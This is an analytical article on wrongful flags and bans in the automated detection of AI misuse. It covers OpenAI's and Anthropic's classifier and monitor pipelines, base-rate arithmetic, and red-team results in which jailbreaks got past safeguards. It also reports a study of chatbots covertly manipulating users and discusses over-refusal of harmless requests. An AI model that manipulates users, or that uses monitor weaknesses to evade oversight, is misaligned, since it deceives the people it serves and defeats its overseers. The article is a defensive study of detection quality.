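# False positives and wrongful bans in the automated detection of AI misuse

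## How AI services detect misuse and act on it

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid some uses, such as building weapons, breaking into other people's computers and sending spam. They enforce these rules with automated detectors that scan all users' traffic. When a detector flags something suspicious, the company may withhold an answer, restrict or close the account, or notify the police. A false positive is a flag on a legitimate request or user, and it can lead to a wrongful ban. False positives are hard to avoid because very few users seek serious harm, so by Bayes' rule even an accurate detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

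OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT handles misuse in biology, where it worries that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Filters on every product with a frontier model block answers that look unsafe. Each block triggers an automated review, and people join the review when OpenAI thinks they are needed. Users can lose their accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases OpenAI may notify the police.

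### Following one request

When a graduate student asks ChatGPT why the respiratory virus in her experiment will not grow, the first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with weapons and to keep answers on dual-use work (legitimate work, such as virology, whose content could also help an attacker) too general for a novice to follow. This training sometimes fails, and detectors exist largely to catch those failures. The GPT-5 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes a test in which specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts to elicit forbidden detail from the reasoning version. Its answers stayed within the rules 92% of the time.

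Two automated checks run in sequence. The first is a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which determines whether a message is about biology. The student's message is, so a slower monitor, which is a reasoning model, then sorts the generated answer into one of three categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as ways around the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying or propagating a self-replicating agent. General scientific explanation counts as low risk. A detailed answer to the student would probably count as high risk dual use, and OpenAI would block it. The same checks cover her messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output on every turn.

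Nothing described so far depends on the student's purpose. OpenAI says the middle category includes work on vaccines and medicines, so the monitor can classify her answer correctly and still stop someone who is doing nothing wrong.

OpenAI has since added a layer, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for its flagship model of September 2026. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers check the model's internal activations while it writes. If the activations resemble patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or stops for good. There are now several topical classifiers, and a positive result from any one of them sends the conversation to the slower monitor. This arrangement will miss less harmful content than a single classifier would, but it will also send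 more harmless text to the monitor.

OpenAI says on a help page about GPT-5.6 that a high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on every request from the same account, including unrelated ones. A student who spends a week asking about a virus may find that a request for a spreadsheet script also takes longer. OpenAI adds that a notice about the checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation. The checks end when recent activity calms down, but new activity that looks risky extends them.

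If the signals continue, the account crosses a risk threshold and OpenAI may escalate it for deeper automated review and "in certain cases, manual review". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which focuses mainly on violence, says reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without capturing intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send it on for closer study or find a violation.

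It is unclear how often a person reviews a case before a sanction takes effect. That April 2026 post from OpenAI implies that trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation. A week later, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* said only that the team "may review flagged content", and the Astra card is just as guarded. Some of the difference may come from the subject (violence in one case, biology and cybersecurity in the other). It is safer to assume that human review is not guaranteed, at least for the lighter sanctions, because a block that has to take effect while the model is still writing cannot wait for a person to read the conversation.

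### The sanctions

OpenAI's responses run from a pause of some seconds to a police report.

| Response | What it costs the user | Can OpenAI reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | Time | The answer follows if the check clears it |
| Blocked answer | One answer | The user can narrow the request and try again |
| Extra checks on the account | Speed on every request | They lapse with time |
| Stricter refusals on the account | Many dual-use answers | Yes |
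| Warning | Nothing yet | Yes, on appeal |
| Loss of a model or capability | The work that depends on it | Yes, on appeal |
| Block on one user of another company's app | OpenAI's models through that app | Not at present |
| Suspension or ban | The account, and perhaps the user's other accounts | Yes, on appeal |
| Police report | Whatever the police then do | No |

OpenAI also offers an optional retry with a weaker model, a step between the delay and the block. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, a warning is a notice and does not suspend the account, though further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also close their other accounts and take steps to stop them from opening new ones.

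OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a separate set of escalating sanctions for developers who build products on its models. OpenAI sorts each request to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Because this could punish a whole company for one customer's behaviour, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code for the individual end user, such as a scrambled version of an email address, and it allows OpenAI to block only that person. OpenAI reserves this block for violations it is highly confident about. It is the only one of these sanctions that can't be reversed, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

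OpenAI promises to reverse most of its other enforcement actions if an appeal succeeds. A reversal restores access, but it doesn't help a user who missed a deadline in the meantime. If OpenAI has reported a user to the police, it can reopen the account the next day, but an officer who read the report will still know what it contained.

Reports to the police seem to be rare. For violence, OpenAI's standard for making a report is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it says most enforcement stays between the company and the user. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities about any of them, and the law did not require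 it to.

### What counts as misuse, and what gets the flag

Those hundreds of people were pursuing severe harm, which is misuse in a narrow sense. Companies also use the word, or similar ones, for any breach of their rules, and the numbers are then much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Its grounds for action include breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so a person whose only offence is living in an unsupported country can fall into the same category as someone seeking nerve gas.

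The two figures differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies and periods, and both count only what a company detected, which may differ greatly from what occurred. Still, a gap that wide would remain even after large corrections. Violations in general are fairly common and bioweapons misuse is extremely rare, so success at detecting "any violation" is weak evidence of how well a bioweapons detector works.

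A detector can flag a single request, a whole conversation or an account, and the rate of misuse also depends on which of these is counted. If ten users each hold ten conversations of ten requests, and one user makes five harmful requests in a single conversation, then 0.5% of the requests, 1% of the conversations and 10% of the accounts involve misuse.

Services have reason to look at whole conversations and accounts, because a message can be harmless alone but alarming as part of a series. OpenAI writes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. But someone who sends a thousand legitimate requests gives the detector a thousand chances to flag one wrongly. If a few wrong flags are enough to mark an account, the people most at risk will be those who use the service most, in the subjects the detectors watch.

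### Four outcomes and six terms

A yes-or-no detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Suppose one checks 1,000 conversations, 100 of which actually involve misuse.

| | Misuse | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Detector passes it | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all conversations that involve misuse (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of misuse conversations that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate conversations that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The flag rate is the share of all conversations that it flags (125 of 1,000, or 12.5%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that involve misuse (80 of 125, or 64%).

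The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the 45 wrongly flagged conversations are 5% of all legitimate conversations but 36% of all flags. If a company reports "5% false positives" without naming the total, its users can't tell which of the two it means.

The sixth term is the threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and they flag conversations that score above the threshold. Suppose the figures above come from a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company raises it to 0.8. The detector might now flag 60 of the 100 misuse conversations and 9 of the 900 legitimate ones. Recall would fall from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, while precision would rise to 87%. Unless the company changes the detector itself, it can reduce false positives only by missing more misuse.

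OpenAI says it tuned its GPT-5 safeguards for high recall, accepting lower precision, and that they will therefore sometimes block safe uses. In tests, the topical classifier had 96% recall and 74% precision, and the slower monitor had 84% recall and 65% precision. About one in three of the monitor's flags was therefore wrong, but the test examples were deliberately hard: attacks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology.

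Those two figures do not fix the false-positive rate, which also depends on how much of the test set was dangerous. If it was half, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples. If it was a tenth, about 5%. Nor does the precision carry over to live traffic, where the base rate is bound to be far lower than in a set built to be difficult. (With 1,000 malicious accounts among 100 million, it would be 0.001%.)

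### Why bans appear in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, presents one for a hypothetical developer and shows how tests of safeguards could support the claim that an AI assistant poses little risk. The British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in that work, says safety cases are needed because measurements of safeguards cannot guide a release decision until someone has said what result is good enough for a given level of risk.

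Safety arguments include detection and bans because nobody expects the blocks on harmful answers to work every time. For GPT-5, OpenAI made two claims. The first is that users cannot cause severe harm while the safeguards are in place. The second is that if harmful help does reach a user, automated and human detection will find it and OpenAI will respond before severe harm follows. The second claim relies on OpenAI's expectation that someone who wants a biological weapon will keep probing the model for weeks or months, which leaves time to notice the person and close the account.

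The claim faced an awkward test before the release of GPT-5, when the same institute, with inside knowledge of the safeguards, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats them) that got past every layer. OpenAI began patching it, and argued that in practice anyone developing such a jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually been banned. That is a reasonable reply, but it requires detection to have high recall against a careful person who may use several accounts, and OpenAI to act on the flags soon enough to matter. The easiest way to achieve both is to set a low threshold and ban quickly, and both measures would affect the student whose virus will not grow. In the Astra card, OpenAI itself describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

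## Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

A service that flags readily and bans quickly will close many legitimate accounts. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people seeking to cause severe harm. If its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, it will flag 900 malicious accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

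The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 legitimate accounts, or 99,999. Of the 100,899 flagged accounts, only about 0.9% are malicious (the detector's precision), which is about 111 legitimate accounts for every malicious one.

The company could still truthfully advertise its detector as 99.9% accurate. But a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 malicious accounts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) calls accuracy completely irrelevant in computer security for this reason. Accuracy gives the same weight to passing a harmless event as to catching an attack, and harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

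### The formula

Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in general form. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate and flagged, so it equals the flag rate. In the example, b is 0.00001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so the numerator is 0.000009, the denominator is 0.00100899, and precision is about 0.0089.

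When misuse is this rare, almost all flags are false positives. The flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate, and better recall hardly improves precision. Catching all 1,000 malicious accounts would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, the detector could make only 900 wrong flags instead of 99,999. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, or nine legitimate accounts in a million.

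Odds are often easier to work with. The likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how many times more likely the detector is to flag a malicious account than a legitimate one. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, so a flag raises the odds that an account is malicious from 1:99,999 to about 1:111. The ratio would have to be about 100,000 for a flagged account to be as likely malicious as legitimate.

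### The argument in intrusion detection

People who build systems to detect computer break-ins have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. This means 1 in 50,000 records contains traces of an intrusion, which is twice the base rate in the example above.

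A detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66% if its false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, its precision is still 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is at best about 2%. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, so at that rate the network's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that people should judge a false-positive rate against the number of intrusions they expect, even if the rate looks small relative to the number of harmless events.

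The calculation is sound, but the inputs are partly guesses. Axelsson calls his base rate subjective. He also assumes that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. His evidence for this came from settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

Axelsson then compared his target of 1 in 100,000 with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best of the detectors that search for the signatures of known attacks. This was better than he had expected a year earlier in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), where he doubted that even this type could reach the target while catching at least half of all intrusions. In 2000 he left the question open, partly because he suspected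 that the harmless traffic in the main test varied too little to set off many false alarms.

Erbacher later found that the best false-positive rates among detectors that do not rely on signatures had fallen about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Using traffic figures from 2011, he calculated that a detector with a typical rate of 0.37% would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour on a large network. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, the network would need some 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is close to a worst case because Erbacher counts individual packets of data, and he accepts that the problem is milder for whole sessions.

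Researchers kept overlooking the problem partly because of how they report results. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and warned that true- and false-positive rates can hide poor precision when attacks are rare. A common chart, the ROC curve, plots one rate against the other. Neither depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether attacks are half of all events or one in a million. On an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100, Arp and colleagues showed that a detector can have an excellent ROC curve but precision too low for many practical uses. Erbacher adds that researchers do not agree on what "false alarm rate" means. Some use it for the share of alarms that are wrong, and a few papers define it as the share of attacks that the detector misses.

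*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse programs that come with Windows. Real examples of such abuse are scarce, so Stamp added synthetic ones to balance the data. In testing, average precision and recall were both above 99%. The detector also caught all 83 malicious commands in a simulation, though some of those came from its training data. Windows Defender caught eight. In a small field trial on live commands from many client machines, the detector produced far more false positives than Stamp expected, which he attributed to the base rate. He gives no count, so it is hard to say how much of the excess came from the base rate and how much from live commands that differed from the test data.

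### Language models as detectors

AI companies now use language models for this work, hoping that a model that can follow the meaning of a text will make fewer mistakes. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this on covert manipulation in a chatbot's answers, such as hidden advertising or invented expertise. (This is misconduct by the model rather than its users, but the detection problem has the same form.) Small models answered 4,000 prompts covering ten kinds of manipulation, with instructions that made about half the answers manipulative. Ten other models then judged the answers, once with a description of the manipulation to look for and once without.

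With the description, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without it, both rates were about 20%. Other judges made very different errors in this harder setting. o3 wrongly flagged 3% of the clean answers and missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% and missed 2%. The newer GPT-5.4 did not solve the problem, since it wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 (10% rather than 19%) but missed more manipulative ones (27% rather than 20%).

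The effect of the base rate is clearest for needless refusals of harmless questions. GPT-4.1 had 99% recall and 82% precision in this category on a roughly balanced test, but its false-positive rate was 24%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 18% if only one answer in twenty were manipulative, and to 0.4% if one in a thousand were.

Srivastav and colleagues calculated the fall in precision with Bayes' rule rather than running the judges on a collection in which manipulation was rare. The study therefore supplies measured error rates for Axelsson's argument but doesn't test it independently. The calculation also assumes that those rates would stay the same in live traffic.

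The calculated precision also depends on false-positive rates too small for a test of this size to measure. For fabricated claims of consensus, GPT-4.1 made no false positives on 200 clean answers, so the formula gives perfect precision at any base rate. But a judge with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 clean answers. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be only about 9%.

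### How strong a flag has to be

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks what likelihood ratio a given precision requires. If p is the precision wanted, the answer is:

required likelihood ratio = p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b

For a precision of 50%, the first fraction is 1, so the required ratio equals the odds against misuse before the flag. It is 19 at a base rate of 5%, 32 at 3% and 99 at 1%. For a precision of 90%, the required ratio is nine times as high.

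Pollanen applies this to the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. In most places, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. At those base rates, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 for half of the labels to be correct, but published studies suggest a ratio of about 2 to 6. Pollanen checked one commercial score, COMPAS, against public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave the high risk label to 39.6% of the people who were later re-arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Precision was 47%, but only because the data used a broad definition of violent reoffending that covered 17.3% of people. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

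Pollanen proves that recalibrating the scores, so that 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend, cannot help. As long as recalibration keeps people in the same order, each cut-off still selects the same people, and its likelihood ratio stays the same. Raising the threshold can help, but it lowers recall. In the earlier example with 1,000 conversations, raising the threshold increased the likelihood ratio from 16 to 60.

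The court figures don't carry over to AI misuse, because a risk score forecasts what someone may do months later, mostly from an old criminal record, while a misuse detector can examine the actual request. A request for step-by-step help with a nerve agent is much better evidence than a list of past arrests. The invented detector's likelihood ratio of 900 is already about 200 times that of the COMPAS label, yet it would have to be 111 times higher for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. The judges that Srivastav and colleagues tested were much closer to the court tools, with average error rates that imply likelihood ratios of about 16 at most.

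### How false flags add up

So far each account has had one chance of a false flag, but many detectors check every exchange. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate exchanges, or 1 in 2,000, and its errors are independent of one another. A user with 1,000 legitimate exchanges has about a 61% chance of never being flagged (0.9995 to the power of 1,000), and so a 39% chance of at least one false flag. That chance is 5% for a user with 100 legitimate exchanges and over 99% for a user with 10,000.

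The difference between per-exchange and per-account error rates matters when comparing published figures. If every user had 1,000 exchanges and a single flag were enough to mark an account, a detector that wrongly marked only 0.1% of innocent accounts could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless exchanges.

The company could instead wait for several flags. If errors are independent, the user with 1,000 exchanges has about a 0.02% chance of collecting five or more, but the user with 10,000 has about a 56% chance. A fixed count that protects ordinary users therefore does little to protect the heaviest users, even though the detector is no more likely to be wrong about each of their exchanges.

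Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches five on average. The system would flag about 226 innocent people in every million, because any 15 of the 1,000 attributes are enough. A false alert seems impossible only if one calculates the chance of matching 15 particular attributes, which is about 3 in 10^35. The user with 10,000 exchanges also collects five false flags on average, so a limit of 15 flags would catch about the same share of such users.

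Small differences in exposure can have large effects under rules of this kind. In the COMPAS data, Pollanen found that Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, but a false-positive rate 2.9 times as high. He offers this as an illustration and does not claim to have shown the cause.

### When false flags cluster

The independence assumption describes real users poorly, though it is convenient. A virologist asks about viruses every day, and whatever made the detector wrongly flag her first question is likely to make it wrongly flag the next one. Someone who uses the service only for recipes may never send a message that scores near the threshold.

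Clustering changes who receives the false flags. If the overall false positive rate stays at 0.05%, a million legitimate users with 1,000 exchanges each will receive 500,000 false flags in total. If the false flags are independent, they fall on about 393,000 people, most of whom get just one. If they all fall on the 2% of users who work in sensitive subjects, only 20,000 people are affected, but each gets about 25.

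The average error rate is identical in the two cases, so users could not work out from a published rate which one they are in. Clustering also defeats the rule that waits for five flags. The rule would spare nearly everyone who has 1,000 exchanges if errors were independent, but it would catch almost all of the 20,000 if errors were clustered. A company that treats 25 flags as separate pieces of evidence will be very confident that the virologist is dangerous, when all 25 may come from the same misunderstanding. Real traffic probably lies between these extremes.

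### When the base rate is unknown

The figure of 1,000 malicious accounts is invented. Nobody knows the true number, and it is difficult to estimate. The table uses the same detector and the same 100 million accounts, and varies only the share that are malicious.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% | About 1,000 |
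| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% | About 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 | About 100,000 | 0.009% | About 10 million |

Precision varies by a factor of about 5,000 depending on the base rate, so any single figure for it is only as reliable as the guess about that rate. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, so a company that knows its false-positive rate can predict fairly well how many legitimate users it will flag, even if it has no idea how many malicious users it will catch.

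With this detector, most flags are correct once more than about 1 account in 900 is malicious. Rule-breaking in general may well be that common, so most flags for it may be correct, but attempts to get biological weapons are almost certainly far rarer. A precision figure therefore means little unless the company also says which kind of misuse it counted and how common that misuse was. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) similarly proposes that developers of systems that interrupt suspected deepfake fraud report precision under a stated base rate for the setting where people will use the system.

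### What a weak flag is good for

A precision of 0.9% would be a terrible basis for automatic bans, since the company would close 111 legitimate accounts for each malicious one. But the detector can still be very useful if a flag leads only to a quick second look. It reduces 100 million accounts to a list of about 100,000 that contains 90% of the malicious ones. An account on that list has about a 1 in 112 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 100,000 for accounts overall.

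*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for network alarms. Acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to signals. After his trial on live commands, Stamp recommended that detectors like his not raise alerts outright, or at least filter them first, for example with a list of commands known to be safe.

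The number of people needed to review flagged accounts depends on how often the service produces a new list. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, reviewing 100,899 accounts would take about 8,400 hours. About five people could do that in a year, but a service that produced a new list of that length every day would need more than a thousand. Reading a user's conversations may also take longer than the five minutes this rate allows for a network alert.

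Some evidence suggests that organisations can tolerate imperfect alarms. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large companies in which 37% of respondents received more than 10,000 alerts a month, and 52% of those alerts were false. Axelsson had expected staff to lose faith in an alarm when about that share of its alerts were false. But the survey figures do not measure how carefully anyone examined the alerts, and an alarm that is wrong half the time is far more reliable than one that is wrong 99% of the time. A reviewer who has just cleared a hundred innocent accounts has good reason to expect the next one to be innocent too, and may clear a malicious account out of habit.

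## What further checks can and cannot correct

A company can run a second automated check on flagged accounts before people review them. Suppose the service in the running example adds a check that catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, with errors independent of the original detector's. The second check flags 810 of the 900 malicious accounts and about 1,000 of the 99,999 legitimate ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%.

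The improvement follows from the likelihood ratios, which are 900 for the detector and 90 (0.9 / 0.01) for the second check. Independent ratios multiply, so together they give 81,000, close to the ratio of about 100,000 needed for a flagged account to be as likely malicious as legitimate. A third independent check as accurate as the second would leave 729 malicious accounts and about 10 legitimate ones. This would raise precision to 99%, but the service would then miss 27% of malicious accounts.

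### When checks make the same mistakes

Most of this gain disappears if the second check repeats the detector's mistakes. The table varies only the share of the detector's false alarms that the second check confirms.

| Second check | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Confirms 1% of false alarms (independent errors) | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% | 81% |
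| Confirms 10% of false alarms | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% | 81% |
| Confirms 30% of false alarms | 810 | About 30,000 | 2.6% | 81% |

An ordinary test of the second check would not distinguish these cases. A check with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about a million accounts if it examined all the legitimate ones, and the 30,000 in the last row could easily be among them. To tell which case applies, the company has to run the second check on accounts that the detector has already wrongly flagged.

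Two checks are likely to share errors if they read the same text, apply the same rules or learned from the same examples. If a detector flags the graduate student because her questions resemble those of someone growing a pathogen for an attack, a more careful model that reads the same questions will flag her for the same reason. If 30,000 legitimate accounts look like misuse to any system that reads only their conversations, further checks of those conversations will confirm all 30,000 flags, and each check will also wrongly clear some malicious accounts. Separating the student from an attacker requires new information, such as proof of where she works, which trusted-access programmes try to collect.

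A second check also can't catch the 100 malicious accounts that the detector passed, because it only reviews accounts the detector flagged. The company can miss fewer of them by lowering the detector's threshold and using the second check to filter out the extra false alarms. This works well when a flag from the detector has no effect on the user by itself.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a system built this way. The system is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. For an early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had it write training examples. They used these to train one classifier that read the user's message and another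 that read the model's answer as it appeared.

On a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. They also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one.

In the same work, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused far more often than the later version with the 0.38-point increase. The work therefore did not show that a single system could both withstand months of human attack and refuse few ordinary requests.

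In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

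Two features of the probe reduce false alarms. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger a flag. Its training also heavily penalises confident predictions of harm in harmless exchanges, because in live use a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This classifier reads the question and answer together, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide the meaning of either. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

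Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges were cleared. The 0.05% is not a false-positive rate, because some of those flags may have been correct.

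Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
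| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is a reduction in computation. In the third design, only about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, but the small one processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total computation. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that computation.

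The gain for legitimate users is smaller than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, a fall of nearly nine-tenths. But their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the fall from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Differences this small may also come from variation in traffic, because the systems did not all guard the same model.

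### How much the red-team result shows

Anthropic paid outside testers to break the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get the system to answer them all. A language model graded each answer against a rubric based on an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

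In about 1,700 hours of work, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design, and it took 30 hours to discover. No strategy produced answers to all eight questions.

A single discovery is weak evidence for ranking the designs. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. At the third design's rate, that chance is nearly 50%, so the test can hardly distinguish the last two designs. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the earlier tests and the later ones.

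The third design also shows the limits of a reward programme. Nobody in the programme found a strategy that drew detailed answers to every question, but expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design may be stronger, but a better-equipped team might find a universal jailbreak even though none was found in 1,700 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked at whether their checks make the same errors. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming with the probe and with two separate classifiers of different sizes. The two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The model's activations apparently contain information that a second classifier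 does not get from the text.

This is good evidence about missed attacks, but it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same scientists, because the exchanges all came from people trying to extract harmful information. The one clue about scientists is discouraging, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did at thresholds that gave the same refusal rate on ordinary chat. The larger classifier can correct some of these errors, but the probe supplies more than half of the final score, so if it wrongly gives a request a very high score, that can outweigh a moderately low score from the classifier.

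### OpenAI's monitors

In OpenAI's two-stage system, by contrast, the fast classifier checks only the topic. This saves much computing but does little to protect legitimate specialists. Nearly everything a virologist asks about her work is biology, so the topic classifier sends it all to the slower monitor, which is her only protection against being wrongly flagged.

The quality of the monitor therefore matters a lot to her and to security researchers in a similar position. OpenAI published test results for the cybersecurity version of the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The monitor had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on users' prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's answers, so about three in four of its flags on answers were wrong.

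As with the biology monitor, these figures come from deliberately difficult examples. If a tenth of the test answers were dangerous, the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. That is as weak as the second check in the last row of the first table, which confirms 30% of false alarms. The one-tenth share is a guess, but the published precision rules out a share above about 26%.

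Most live traffic is easier than this, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a closer look can clear the great majority of escalated exchanges. The difficult cases remain, and they matter most to specialists. In *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, OpenAI expected only "a very small portion of traffic" to be rerouted to a less capable model, but that could still include a large portion of what penetration testers send.

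OpenAI also has evidence that its layers miss different attacks, since jailbreaks that got past the model's training rarely got past its monitor. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the model. OpenAI examined 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

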